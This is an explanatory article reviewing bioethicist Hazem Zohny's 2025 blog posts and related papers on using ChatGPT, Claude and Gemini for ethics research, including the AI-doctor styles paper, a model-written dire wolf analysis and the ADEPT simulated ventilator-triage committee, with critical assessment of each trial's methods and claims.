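# Hazem Zohny's Practical Ethics blog posts on ChatGPT and generative AI

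## Who Hazem Zohny is, and what he posted when

Hazem Zohny is a bioethicist at the University of Oxford. Between March and August 2025 he published several posts on the blog *Practical Ethics*. In most of them, he gives an AI system work that ethicists do and publishes the result with his own verdict. His field, practical ethics, is the branch of philosophy that applies moral reasoning to concrete questions of policy, medicine and daily life, such as who should get a ventilator when there are too few, or whether police may scan the faces of a carnival crowd.

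Hazem Zohny is a Senior Research Fellow at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, jointly with NeuroSec, a group in the University of Oxford's Department of Psychiatry. He has worked at Oxford since December 2017 and leads projects there on language models in clinical communication, ethical deliberation and policy. Before working on AI, he wrote his doctorate at the University of Otago in New Zealand on human enhancement, the use of drugs and other technology to improve healthy people. The University of Oxford lists *The Myth of Cognitive Enhancement Drugs* among his papers from those years.

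The centre, now the Uehiro Oxford Institute, publishes *Practical Ethics*, a blog aimed at the general public. Its researchers write many of the posts, and others come from guests and entrants for a student essay prize. In the blog post *Practically Prompted* (2025), which introduces a series of AI-written posts, Zohny hopes that language models could let academics respond to the news in real time and help the public think clearly about it.

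A large language model (LLM) learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write replies to instructions. *What's in the Chatterbox* (Okerlund, Klasky and colleagues, 2022) lists summarising and translating among the things LLMs can do. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on LLMs. "Generative AI" is a wider term that also covers systems that make pictures or sound. A prompt is the written instruction a person gives the model. It may be a single line or several pages that set the steps, the format and the point of view. The quality of a model's work can depend heavily on the prompt, so each of Zohny's trials tests a model and a prompt together.

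### ChatGPT and the student essay

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (Alser and Waisberg, 2023, *Concerns with the Usage of ChatGPT in Academia and Medicine*). *Practical Ethics* published its first post about it that December. Julian Koplin and Joshua Hatherley of Monash University wrote the post as guests, and Zohny was not involved.

Koplin and Hatherley begin *It has become possible to use cutting-edge AI language models to generate...* with six paragraphs against student essays written by ChatGPT. According to these paragraphs, students who hand in generated text commit plagiarism because they do not credit the source. They may also not understand the text, and so may repeat its mistakes. The essays will be shallow, since the program cannot think for itself. And students who can get an essay for nothing have little reason to engage with the material, so their critical thinking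 suffers. The ending is a little inconsistent, since it allows generated text in drafts if the student credits and checks it, but then asks institutions not to tolerate the practice.

A heading then states that an AI wrote everything so far. Several paragraphs explain the trick and express regret about its implications. Another heading states that an AI wrote those paragraphs too. The two humans wrote the text after that heading.

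Koplin and Hatherley thought both pieces were neither brilliant nor terrible, and said they could not have told them from the work of a competent undergraduate. They also credited the opening with finding all the main problems that ChatGPT poses for education. This was only a demonstration. Both judges knew where the text came from, and they did not measure how many readers were fooled. Their verdict still undermines one step in the AI-written argument. If generated essays were reliably shallow, markers could catch them by marking as usual, but Koplin and Hatherley said they could not have done so with these two.

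The argument about learning is stronger, because a student who can pass without thinking has less reason to think. The charge of plagiarism needs restating. As Koplin and Hatherley point out, ChatGPT does not copy its sentences from published sources, which is why software that looks for copied text may miss them. The student is dishonest in claiming to have done work they did not do, whether or not there is another author to credit.

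The human-written half of the post is harsher about language models' understanding than the AI-written half. It applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, speech made without regard for whether it is true, to language models, which on this view grasp connections between words and nothing about the world. One example is a claim generated by Galactica, Meta's science model, that 28 giraffes had flown on a lunar mission. Yet Koplin and Hatherley also asked ChatGPT how a luck egalitarian (someone who thinks it unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck) might respond to heavy spending on research into slowing ageing, and they would probably have given the answer a high grade. The argument about a lack of understanding is therefore a reason not to trust ChatGPT for advice, but it does little to protect the essay as a test of students.

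One reader commented that within a year recommendations like theirs would look trite if not naive, which was about half right. They warned that software for detecting AI text would lead to false accusations against students whose own writing reads like a robot's. They considered letting students use ChatGPT as a writing assistant and marking the argument more strictly, though students would lose some writing skill. They also suggested setting questions on little-known papers or current events, about which ChatGPT had little information. When they tried it on recent news, it discussed articles that did not exist. That gap closed quickly. In Practical Ethics' *Practically Prompted #1* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model searched the web, picked a story from the previous week and, as far as Zohny could tell, reported it accurately. The last item on their list, a "desperate measure", was to have students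 write essays by hand in a supervised room, which does not depend on gaps in ChatGPT's information.

Zohny writes little about students in his own posts. When he worries about lost skills in the Practical Ethics post *Dire Wolves and Deep Prompts*, he is thinking of early-career researchers.

### Journal articles, 2023 and 2024

Zohny wrote about generative AI in a journal before he did so on the blog. *Ethics of generative AI* (Zohny, McMillan and King, 2023) is a two-page editorial in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. According to its publication history, the journal received and accepted the editorial on 9 January 2023 and published it on 24 January, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

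A year later, Zohny, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) reviewed the debate in a second editorial, *Generative AI and medical ethics*. They wrote that much of it had moved on from whether people may use LLMs at all, at work or at school, to the criteria for using them well in particular fields. They thought a general ban was neither possible nor desirable, and concluded that people need to learn to live with the technology and reduce its risks. In his 2025 posts, Zohny more or less takes this for granted and writes much more about what happens when ethicists use language models than about whether they may.

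Zohny's fullest statement of his views on scholarship from this period is a reply to *AUTOGEN*, a paper by Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues. They had fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, by training it further on their own published papers. They trained three versions on one author's papers each and a fourth on the papers of all three. They then gave each version the title and abstract of a paper and asked for an introduction. By their own informal assessment, many of the results were better than those of ordinary GPT-3 in style, overall quality and new ideas, though the quality also varied more. They worried that the tool might most help scholars who were already ahead, because those with many publications have more text to train it on, a pattern known as the Matthew effect. They also worried that academic writing might all start to sound alike.

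Zohny replied to the AUTOGEN paper in October 2023 with *Reimagining scholarship*, published in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. The AUTOGEN team summarised his argument in their response to commentators, *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, and found it remarkable because it reversed several of their worries.

Zohny suggested that junior scholars could fine-tune a model on senior colleagues' papers to narrow the gap that the Matthew effect creates between them. He answered the intellectual property objection by saying that nobody owns a writing style and that copyright exceptions for fair and transformative use may cover the articles. The AUTOGEN team liked a version of this idea for scholars whose impairments had kept them from publishing much, provided the senior colleague gave permission.

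The proposal would level the ability to produce good academic prose, but it might not level careers. Schrepel (2026) argues in *The Matthew Effect at Scale* that when writing takes little effort, output explodes, attention becomes scarce, and the gains in reputation go mostly to established scholars. Zohny is right if weak prose was what held junior researchers back. But once everybody can write fluently, the likelier obstacle for junior researchers seems to be getting anyone to read their work. A borrowed style does not help much with that, and senior colleagues have the same tool.

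Zohny was also relaxed about language models making academic writing more alike. Individual academics often write opaquely and the models usually write clearly, so he thought some convergence might be an improvement. This is hard to dispute as a point about prose, but another commentator, Alexandre Erler, was concerned with ideas. He suggested that scholars who go to the same models for inspiration may drift towards the same topics and even the same answers, which clearer prose would not prevent. Koplin and Hatherley had already found a small example of this when they asked ChatGPT ten times for a story beginning "The woman was a...". In eight of the stories she was "a force to be reckoned with", and in the other two she was a force of nature.

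The AUTOGEN team had thought about models that help a scholar write, and was most impressed by Zohny's suggestion that models could also adapt a finished paper to whoever is reading it. The team tried this on Zohny's own commentary, using Claude 2 to write a one-sentence summary for a five-year-old and GPT-4 to make flash cards and a visual outline. Nobody tested whether readers learned more this way. Zohny did something similar in a March 2025 post, having Claude recast an ethics paper for empirical researchers and policymakers.

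### The posts of 2025

None of this appeared on the blog at the time. Practical Ethics' *Hazem Zohny* archive has no posts between one from the summer of 2022, on holding politicians' public statements to the standards of advertising, and the first post on AI, from March 2025. The blog did discuss ChatGPT in those years. Its *artificial intelligence* page lists posts by César Palacios-González, on false accusations of sexual harassment that ChatGPT produced, and by Alberto Giubilini, on whether trust is an attitude one can have towards software. Zohny is not listed as a co-author of either.

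Nine posts followed in about five months. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Practically Prompted* page gives exact dates for the last four. *Press Replay on Ethics* is undated, but it refers to Zohny's *Simulating Ethics*, a preprint from May 2025, and comes before the June series in the blog's archive.

| Date | Post | Model | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2025 | *The Doctor Will Speak as You Prefer?*, with three co-authors | GPT-4 (OpenAI), in the paper behind the post | Explained a medical case in four styles |
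| March 2025 | *Bridging the Gaps* | Claude (Anthropic) | Audited a paper that Zohny co-wrote |
| April 2025 | *Dire Wolves and Deep Prompts* | Gemini 2.5 (Google), with its Deep Research feature | Wrote a long ethical analysis |
| May or June 2025 | *Press Replay on Ethics* | The post does not name it | Played the members of an ethics committee |
| June 2025 | *Practically Prompted*, introduction | o3 (OpenAI), for the series | Nothing yet: the post sets out the plan |
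| 30 June 2025 | *Practically Prompted #1*, on a miscarriage-risk test | o3 | Chose the topic and wrote the post |
| 14 July 2025 | *Practically Prompted #2*, on the EU's AI code of practice | o3 | The same |
| 28 July 2025 | *Practically Prompted #3*, on online age checks | o3 | The same |
| 12 August 2025 | *Practically Prompted #4*, on facial recognition at Notting Hill Carnival | o3 | The same |

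Zohny rarely uses the word "ChatGPT" in these posts. He refers to OpenAI's technology by the names of particular models, and his verdicts apply to those models as they were in 2025.

The earliest post is the only one about medicine rather than ethicists' own work. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) wrote *The doctor will speak as you prefer* for the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, and *Practical Ethics* reprinted it. They start from the fact that patients can seldom predict how their doctor will talk to them. A paternalistic doctor tells the patient what to do. An informative one lays out the facts and leaves the decision to the patient, an interpretive one helps the patient work out what matters to them, and a deliberative one discusses what would be best. A language model can adopt any of these styles on request, so patients could choose.

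The post draws on *Which AI doctor would you like to see* (Zohny, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a proof of concept in which GPT-4 produced the four styles when asked. No patients took part, so the paper does not show whether patients would recognise the styles, want the choice or benefit from it. Zohny gave the same paper to Claude later that month.

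## Using Claude and Gemini for ethics research

### GPT-4 as four kinds of doctor

The four styles in the paper on AI doctors come from Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel, who described them in 1992 as models of how a doctor can deal with a patient. Zohny and colleagues argue that none of them suits everybody. Giving orders may be right in an emergency, while a long talk about values takes time and skill that many doctors lack. Patients have reason to want a say in the style, because it affects how much they control their own care. Time is less of a constraint for a language model, and letting patients choose the style would give them more autonomy, at least in this respect. It might also help them understand their illness and keep to their treatment.

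To show that a model could imitate the styles, they took a case from the Emanuels' paper about a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5 cm oestrogen-sensitive breast tumour. They gave GPT-4 the case and a description of one style, and told it to write a conversation between the patient and a doctor who used that style. GPT-4 wrote the patient's lines as well as the doctor's, so the exercise didn't test how the doctor would respond to someone confused or upset.

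The paternalistic doctor recommended a mastectomy and warned against delay. The interpretive doctor asked what mattered most in the patient's life, heard about a divorce, a job and children, and arrived at a plan that avoided chemotherapy if possible. The deliberative doctor and the patient settled on a lumpectomy with radiation. With only one conversation per style, the different operations for the same tumour could be due to chance, but the result suggests that a patient who picks a manner of speaking may also be unknowingly picking a treatment. The prompt for the deliberative doctor described one who suggests why some health-related values are worthier than others, but in the excerpts printed in the paper, the doctor mostly asks the patient which values matter to her, which is closer to the interpretive style.

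Zohny and colleagues worry most that patients will choose the style that suits the beliefs they already have. A patient who prizes independence may choose a doctor who only lists the facts, and then nobody challenges the patient's false assumptions. A patient who likes to defer to experts may choose the paternalistic doctor and get even less practice at deciding. Ordinary medicine protects against this by accident, since patients meet a variety of doctors. Zohny and colleagues reply that patients should not have to adapt to whichever doctor they get, and that a model could explain the trade-offs before they choose. The team built one version of ChatGPT to do this and another to play devil's advocate.

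They are right that luck is a poor safeguard, but the answer is only partial, because the people who most need a devil's advocate are probably the least likely to ask for one. Having every style correct factual mistakes would be simpler, and people could still choose the manner they prefer.

In the blog version, Zohny and colleagues complain that AI ethicists raise concerns before there are data, and then admit that they speculated about manipulation anyway. Readers' comments were mostly about informed consent, and one doubted that judges would be satisfied with an AI's part in it.

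### Claude audits the paper

In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Bridging the Gaps*, Zohny had Claude work out which data the paper needed. He complains that papers in his field typically end with a vague call for "future research", and he blames the incentives of academic publishing. Ethics journals want philosophical analysis, and their readers care more about moral argument than study details. A precise plan for testing a paper's factual assumptions would make the paper unwieldy and please few of those readers, so authors leave the plan out. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It consists of an AI-generated summary of 43 papers from a single journal, which Zohny offers only as a quick indication.

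His remedy is a model-written supplement to each paper. He gave Claude standing instructions for going through any ethics paper in the same order. Claude first outlines the argument and lists its factual claims. It then picks out the empirical claims that the paper's ethical conclusion depends on. For each one, it grades the evidence, writes a research question and a hypothesis, describes a decisive finding and names the disciplines that could look for it. It also advises on what to believe in the meantime.

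Claude found four load-bearing claims in the paper on AI doctors.

| Load-bearing claim | Claude's grade for the evidence | Research question |
|---|---|---|
| Language models can imitate the different styles | Weak/theoretical | Can patients tell the styles apart? |
| Patients differ in the style they prefer | Moderate | How do preferences vary between groups, illnesses and settings? |
| Patients would benefit from choosing | Weak/theoretical | Does choosing improve healthcare outcomes? |
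| Models offer advantages over the present lottery | Weak/theoretical | How do they compare with ordinary consultations? |

Claude graded the evidence that patients would benefit from choosing a style as weak, because the paper argues from autonomy and has no data linking that choice to better results. Claude hypothesized that patients who choose will understand more, be more satisfied, keep to their treatment better and end up healthier than patients who cannot choose. The decisive finding would be that choosing causes these better outcomes, which researchers could test by letting a random half of the patients choose and assigning a style to the rest.

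That finding would not decide the ethical question, though. The paper argues that patients have a reason to want the choice because it concerns their own care, and they would still have that reason if choosing made them no healthier. Claude mentioned autonomy when it set out the claim but left it out of the research question. It also didn't describe a result that would count against the paper. An obvious one is that patients who choose do worse because they pick a style that leaves their mistakes uncorrected, which is the main concern raised in the paper. Claude also wrote that the claim about preferences would be false if one style were optimal for everyone, but patients can prefer different styles even if one is best for all of them.

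Zohny thought the audit "certainly improves on our original paper", and he was impressed that Claude had extracted the four claims. He also asked for detailed experimental designs but trusted those less. Claude did find the claims that the argument needs, and as a co-author Zohny is well placed to judge that. The grades are less of an achievement, because the paper already lists the lack of testing with patients among its limitations. Claude mostly added order, which was what Zohny wanted, but its value depends on whether empirical researchers would use it. He leaves asking them as the next step.

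*Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (2026) tested the same kind of work in computer engineering and included the human comparison that Zohny's trial lacked. Ten graduate students analysed two papers each, answering the same four questions as an AI system, including one about hidden assumptions. Judges compared the analyses in pairs. The plan was to hide which analyses were the AI's, but a pilot showed that readers could easily recognise them by their uniformity and completeness. Completeness also makes a filled-in template persuasive, and Zohny warns that such analyses may create an illusion of comprehensiveness where gaps remain.

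He ran into this problem himself when he used a second set of instructions to have Claude turn the same paper into advice for British policymakers. Claude drew five principles from it, on patients' preferences, AI as a complement to doctors, manipulation, equal access and further research. It matched them to existing policies and proposed new ones, including a national pilot programme and standards for language models in healthcare. It also listed seven offices to contact first and ten networks and events to use. The paper had mentioned none of the bodies involved. Zohny added that he lacked the policy expertise to verify whether any of this was useful.

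Claude named NHS Digital as a stakeholder, although that body had become part of NHS England in February 2023. A health policy specialist would notice this error at once, but an ethicist, the intended user of the tool, might well not. The audit of empirical claims was a safer use of Claude because Zohny could check it against a paper he knew.

### The dire wolf analysis

In April 2025, after the American company Colossal Biosciences announced the return of the extinct dire wolf, Zohny gave a model a larger task. The animals were grey wolves genetically engineered to have some dire wolf traits. Zohny writes in his Practical Ethics post that he began with Deep Research, a Gemini feature that searches many web pages and writes a long report with references. He asked for an account of the news, the wider debate about reviving extinct species, the ethics literature and the main regulatory questions.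 He reports that within minutes he had 12,000 words and 93 references, none of them invented.

He then gave the standard Gemini 2.5 model five detailed prompts that followed the stages of an ethical analysis. Gemini defined the subject and scope, set out the values, stakeholders and arguments, applied ethical theories, compared alternatives, and made recommendations. This produced another 5,000 words.

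Zohny was "fairly blown away" by Gemini's analysis. It identified the central issues, such as animal welfare and ecological risk, and included the question of how to weigh predictable suffering against uncertain benefits. Its list of affected parties was more complete than one he might have written. It also included tables he hadn't asked for, which he found clearer than most tables made by people. He thought professional ethicists could reasonably disagree with some of its finer points, which he considered a significant threshold for a language model to reach.

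He had three criticisms. The report did not cover the ethical theories in enough depth, though separate prompts on particular theories greatly improved this. It only synthesized what Gemini had found online and offered nothing new, although he had not asked for novelty. The sources were also poor in places. Some of the listed works did not appear in the report's text, the academic ones were limited to those free to read online, and a couple of items were social media discussions. The 5,000-word analysis cited only the report, so it was not based directly on the literature.

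One of the tables illustrates the lack of depth. Gemini compared four alternatives to making the wolves and gave "halt the project" a high score on consequentialist grounds, partly because the resources would go to conservation that is likely to be more effective. But Colossal is a private company, and its investors need not give the money to conservation if the project is halted. Gemini assumed they would, which is a load-bearing empirical claim in the terms of Zohny's March audit. Zohny found other gaps with follow-up prompts, which worked because he knew what to ask for. When he had Gemini argue the contrary case, or take the view of a defence official overseeing biological research, its answers revealed a bias against technology in the first analysis and a missing argument about military uses.

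His finding that every reference was real does not show that the references support the report's statements. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that they consistently linked to working, relevant pages but did worst on factual accuracy, which fell further with deeper searching. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited Gemini's deep research four months after Zohny's trial and classed 53.6% of its statements as unsupported. Results are better for whether statements are true, which they can be even when the cited page does not support them. In *DeepResearchEval* (2026), an AI checker marked about 77% of the statements from Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research as right and about 5% as wrong, and left the rest undecided. Zohny's post covers which sources Gemini found and whether they exist, so a reader relying on the report would still have to check their contents.

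### Weeks of a colleague's work

Zohny writes that if a colleague had sent him the analysis as a first completed draft, he would have assumed it took weeks. This is a judgement about labour, and the length alone could have produced it, since a person would need weeks to write 17,000 words with 93 references whether or not they were any good. Zohny was the only judge, he knew that a machine had written the text, and he had no human draft to compare it with. He also remarks that a year earlier models had struggled with anything over 800 words, so his expectations may have been low.

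More careful tests partly support him on quality. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) had six models and a group of people without philosophical training analyse twelve short moral cases. Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, reports that judges who did not know the source rated the models' answers at least as favourably as the human ones. In later work, Lazar's team had models write checklists for grading moral reasoning and concluded that the models matched human experts at this task. Lazar is wary of simple preference ratings, because length and style often sway them. He also points out that whoever condenses a real situation to under 500 words has already picked out most of what matters. Gemini had to find its own material on the dire wolves, so good results on short cases do not show that it found the right things.

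Some editors have a worse impression. In a discussion on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Greco wrote that submissions that strike him as AI-written go on for pages saying very little, or have other serious faults. He may not recognize the good ones as AI-written. But Zohny's test was biased the other way, because he steered the model through every stage and chose what to publish.

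Using another model as a second judge would not have helped much. *LLM-REVal* (2025) asked people to choose between the papers in 15 pairs where AI reviewers had scored the AI-written paper well above the human one. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to leave the judgment to models. It would have been a much better test to have a few ethicists read Gemini's analysis alongside a colleague's draft, without knowing which was which.

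Even then, the comparison would leave out the evidence that authorship provides. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) argues that we have more reason to think a view is worth considering when a human expert wrote the text than when a model produced the same words. A colleague who spends weeks on dire wolves presumably believes there is something to say about them, whereas Gemini would have written at the same length on any topic Zohny gave it.

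### Research taste and junior researchers

Based on the trial, Zohny predicts that as models take over literature reviews and first drafts, the crucial human skill will become "research taste", the expertise to ask good questions and recognize promising lines of inquiry. He expects writing prompts and evaluating output to become important skills too, along with reading the reasoning that models print before they answer. He thinks this reasoning could show exactly where two moral arguments diverge, even if it does not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer.

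Zohny calls himself hesitantly optimistic but lists many dangers. Long, convincing reports could make ethics review even more of a box-ticking exercise. Moral argument could become uniform, a danger he takes more seriously here than in 2023, when he was thinking about prose. Early-career researchers could lose skills, or never acquire them, if their job shifts from reviewing and drafting to testing prompts and checking output. Funders might even pay for computing instead of people. He still expects the tools to augment ethicists rather than replace them.

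The part about routine work has held up well. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a deep research system that found about ten times as much of the relevant literature as an ordinary keyword search. Simon Goldstein's *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* describes an example of the division of labour Zohny had in mind. The journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published a paper written mostly by Claude. Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, much as a heavy-handed doctoral supervisor would.

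It is less clear that taste will stay human. Scientific American describes the AI Scientist, a system that takes a general topic in machine learning, generates hypotheses and discards those that are not novel. For now, models seem weaker at telling the very good from the good. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models from three companies scored accepted conference papers higher than rejected ones, but none reproduced the gap in human reviewers' scores between ordinary accepted papers and those chosen for a talk. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because reviewers' scores help decide which papers get a talk.

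The bigger difficulty is how future ethicists will develop taste. Goldstein could act as supervisor because he was already a trained philosopher. People usually learn which questions are promising by reading a lot of mediocre literature and writing drafts that fail, and Zohny expects models to take over this work. He lists taste as the skill of the future and de-skilling as a danger, but doesn't ask whether de-skilling would undermine taste. If it does, today's senior ethicists will benefit from these tools, but the next generation will have nobody with the experience to direct them.

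A post on Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, adds that "grunt work" is one of the few sources of income graduate students can hope for, and that philosophers who work alone with a chatbot give up the conversation with colleagues that philosophy is supposed to consist of. The remedy would be to keep some reviewing and drafting as training even when a model could do it faster. Departments can fairly easily require that of doctoral students, but it is harder to see who would pay for it after the doctorate.

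*Curb your enthusiasm* (Ferrario and Biller-Andorno, 2024) makes an earlier case for caution through an argument in a bar between a technology enthusiast and a medical ethicist. The ethicist argues that language models are useful but not expert, because they retrieve information well but only compute the probabilities of words and do not understand the questions. The ethicist adds that expertise also requires conscientiousness, curiosity and humility, which nobody can ascribe to the models. This was a poor prediction about performance, since models now match experts on some of the tasks in Lazar's tests, whatever goes on inside them. The point about conscientiousness has held up better. Gemini listed works that its report never cited, which a careful scholar would have fixed before anyone else saw the report, but Zohny had to notice the problem.

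### Originality after the mathematics of 2026

Zohny wrote in April 2025 that language models were, for the time being, stronger at synthesis and structured analysis than at true conceptual or normative originality. As a general claim about AI, this no longer holds. During 2026 AI systems solved open problems in mathematics that had defeated people for decades, and finding a new proof takes more than summarizing what is online. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, published on Schneier on Security in August 2026, argued that AI recombined existing ideas and had not built substantial new theories, but it appeared before the autumn's results.

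Ethics is different because nobody can check an answer in the same way. In mathematics, Collas (2026) writes, "a proof answers to no one’s permission". A new moral argument has no such test, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about it. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing* argues that this makes originality in ethics hard to train for and to recognise. The essay allows one exception for proofs within moral philosophy, which derive conclusions from plausible principles. An example is Gustaf Arrhenius's theorem that every theory of population ethics must accept some counterintuitive conclusion. Skill in mathematics ought to carry over to such work, though people would still have to decide which principle to give up.

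For the rest of ethics, Tod Chambers suggests a test in The Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar?*. A model would have to surprise us, as the first people to question whether deafness is a disability did, and notice for itself that something in the world needs correcting. One reader gave Claude the essay and posted its reply. Claude criticised the practice of asking children to assent to treatment, arguing that doctors honour a yes but override a no, and proposed giving children a growing right to make mistakes, which it called "standing-to-be-wrong". It then conceded that the idea resembles "dignity of risk" from disability ethics and was a recombination. Most published bioethics is recombination too, much of it useful, so Chambers's test may be too strict for the field. Still, Claude's reply goes further than anything Zohny reports from the dire wolf trial, though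 he hadn't asked Gemini for a new idea there.

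## A simulated ethics committee

For his next trial, Zohny had one model play six people who disagreed. The Practical Ethics post *Press Replay on Ethics*, which summarises his preprint *Simulating Ethics*, begins by criticising how hospital ethics boards and policy advisory groups settle conflicts between values such as fairness and efficiency. Outsiders rarely see which arguments the members rejected, and cannot tell how different members would have decided. Zohny thinks language models could make this worse, because anyone can now generate a polished, well-cited report for any half-sensible position. He had recently seen Gemini quickly produce a long report on dire wolves.

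His response is ADEPT, the AI Deliberative Ethics Protocol Toolkit, a program that stages and records debates between personas. A persona is a role given to a language model, such as a Kantian or an intensive-care nurse, with stated commitments and ways of arguing.

### How ADEPT works

The user supplies a scenario and a list of possible policies, then picks the panel. Each persona is a plain text file that anyone can edit, containing its moral commitments, typical questions and a reading list. The personas make opening statements in the first round, rebut one another in the second, and each vote for one policy by secret ballot in the third. ADEPT stores every prompt, reply and vote.

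Zohny ran all the personas on OpenAI's o3, so the six members of a panel were the same model with six sets of instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then did a first-pass analysis of the transcripts.

The log is more complete than the minutes of any real committee, and a reader can find exactly where an argument first came up. But it shows only what o3 wrote in a persona's name, and the reason a persona gives for its vote may not be what produced the vote. The log also doesn't make the human committee's deliberations more transparent. And someone who wanted a particular policy could try different panels until one backed it, then publish that debate with all its files. The result would be the kind of polished case for a chosen position that Zohny worries about, and readers could detect it only if they also saw the discarded panels.

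### The ventilator debates

The test case comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. There are 32 ventilators for 58 patients, so 26 must go without, at least at first. The personas choose from four rules.

| Rule | Who gets a ventilator | May doctors take it away for another patient? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dynamic prognosis | Those most likely to survive, with a new check every 48 hours | Yes |
| 2. Clinical and equity lottery | Those with the best prognosis; a lottery that slightly favours deprived areas and NHS staff breaks ties | The rule does not mention it |
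| 3. One-shot allocation | Those with the best prognosis, decided once | No; treatment stops only if it becomes futile |
| 4. Instrumental-value boost | As in rule 1, with extra points for essential workers | Yes |

Four personas sat on both panels: a consequentialist (who judges a policy by its results), an intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist (who asks what a person of good character would do). In the first debate, the other two members were a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist (who starts from people's relationships and dependence on one another). In the second, they were a Kantian (who holds that some duties apply whatever the results) and a legal adviser.

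| Persona | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care nurse | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Consequentialist | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
| Disability-rights advocate | Rule 2 | Rule 2 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Rule 2 | Not on the panel |
| Care ethicist | Rule 2 | Not on the panel |
| Kantian | Not on the panel | Rule 3 |
| Legal adviser | Not on the panel | Rule 2 |

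Rule 2 won by four votes to two in both debates. The two dissenters in the first debate wanted doctors to be able to move a ventilator to a patient with better chances, while the two in the second wanted a firm promise that doctors never would. Although the result was the same, support for the rules that expressly allow such a move fell from two votes to none.

The preprint's abstract describes the winning policy, rule 2, as "crucially avoiding the withdrawal of ventilators for reallocation", but rule 2 doesn't mention withdrawal. In the first debate, the disability-rights advocate, the care ethicist and the Catholic bioethicist all objected to withdrawal, yet voted for rule 2 rather than rule 3, which forbade it. They seem to have read a ban into rule 2, as Zohny did. Under the rule as written, doctors would have to decide for themselves what to do when a ventilated patient gets worse and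 somebody with better chances arrives, which was the main thing the panels disagreed about.

### Why the nurse and the consequentialist moved

According to the Practical Ethics post, the nurse changed sides after the legal adviser explained what might happen to someone who withdrew a ventilator to give it to another patient. The legal adviser argued that rules 1 and 4 were non-starters because they risked breaching UK law and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The consequentialist changed position after considering the harm from lawsuits, lost public trust and moral injury (the lasting distress of staff who have had to do something they believe is wrong).

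Each persona voted only once per debate, so these are differences between two separate runs, not recorded changes of mind within a debate. In the preprint, Zohny calls the consequentialist's shift "adaptively convenient". His suspicion seems right, because lawsuits and moral injury would have been just as harmful in the first debate, and a consequentialist should have counted them there too.

The legal argument was also weaker than its effect on the vote suggests. Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020), in *Is withdrawing treatment really more problematic than withholding treatment?*, found that doctors were getting conflicting advice. The Medical Defence Union, which advises on legal risk, told its members not to withdraw life-saving treatment that was in a patient's interests unless a court had first ruled the withdrawal lawful. The British Medical Association thought that, in an extreme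 shortage, doctors could lawfully refuse treatment to one patient when another had higher priority, and it saw no ethical difference between withdrawing treatment and withholding it. Cameron and colleagues add that a doctor may risk liability for homicide by omission by withholding treatment or by withdrawing it, since a senior English judge had classed switching off a ventilator as an omission to treat. If so, rule 2 also carries legal risk, because it denies ventilators to patients who will die without them. The legal adviser was right that there was a risk, but it did not justify ruling out two of the four policies.

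Zohny had helped to collect some evidence on public trust. For *Which factors should be included in triage?* (2020), Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues surveyed 763 people chosen to be representative of the UK population about a patient who had spent two weeks in intensive care without improving and a new arrival with a higher chance of survival. When the gap between their chances was large, 58% to 86% would have given the new arrival the ventilator. When the chances were 49% and 51%, only 34% would. A later survey, *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, found that people did look more favourably on a patient who was already on the only ventilator. Answers about imaginary patients are a poor guide to how the public would react to a real death, but they are some evidence against assuming that withdrawing a ventilator would destroy trust.

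### What two debates can establish

According to the abstract, the new members changed the final positions of four continuing personas. The vote tables show three changes, by the nurse, the consequentialist and the virtue ethicist. The only other persona who stayed on the panel, the disability-rights advocate, voted for rule 2 both times. Zohny may therefore have been counting changes in argument as well as in votes, but if "final positions" means votes, the figure is wrong.

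The abstract also presents the debates as evidence that the perspectives on a panel can materially change the outcome. But the outcome in the ordinary sense, the policy chosen, stayed the same. The Practical Ethics post more accurately says that swapping two personas reshaped the arguments and alliances.

Even this more modest claim rests on one run of each panel. Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If the nurse were equally likely to vote for rule 1 or rule 2 and ignored everyone else, the nurse's votes in two debates would still differ half the time. The preprint reports a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words), but Microsoft lists temperature among the settings that reasoning models such as o3 do not support, so it is unclear what the figure means here. Anyone can "replay" a debate in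 the sense of rereading its log, but running the debate again might produce a different vote.

Zohny also changed two seats at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. The nurse's stated reason suggests that the legal adviser did, and the virtue ethicist ended up voting with the Kantian, but losing the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist could also have had an effect. To find out, he would need to compare panels that differ in a single seat and run each one many times. Unlike a human committee, a program can do this, so it is a pity that he stopped at two debates.

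Zohny describes ADEPT as a controlled laboratory for moral reasoning, not an oracle that delivers the correct answer. That is a sensible aim, but an experimenter would repeat the trial and vary one thing at a time, and so far he has shown only that the system runs.

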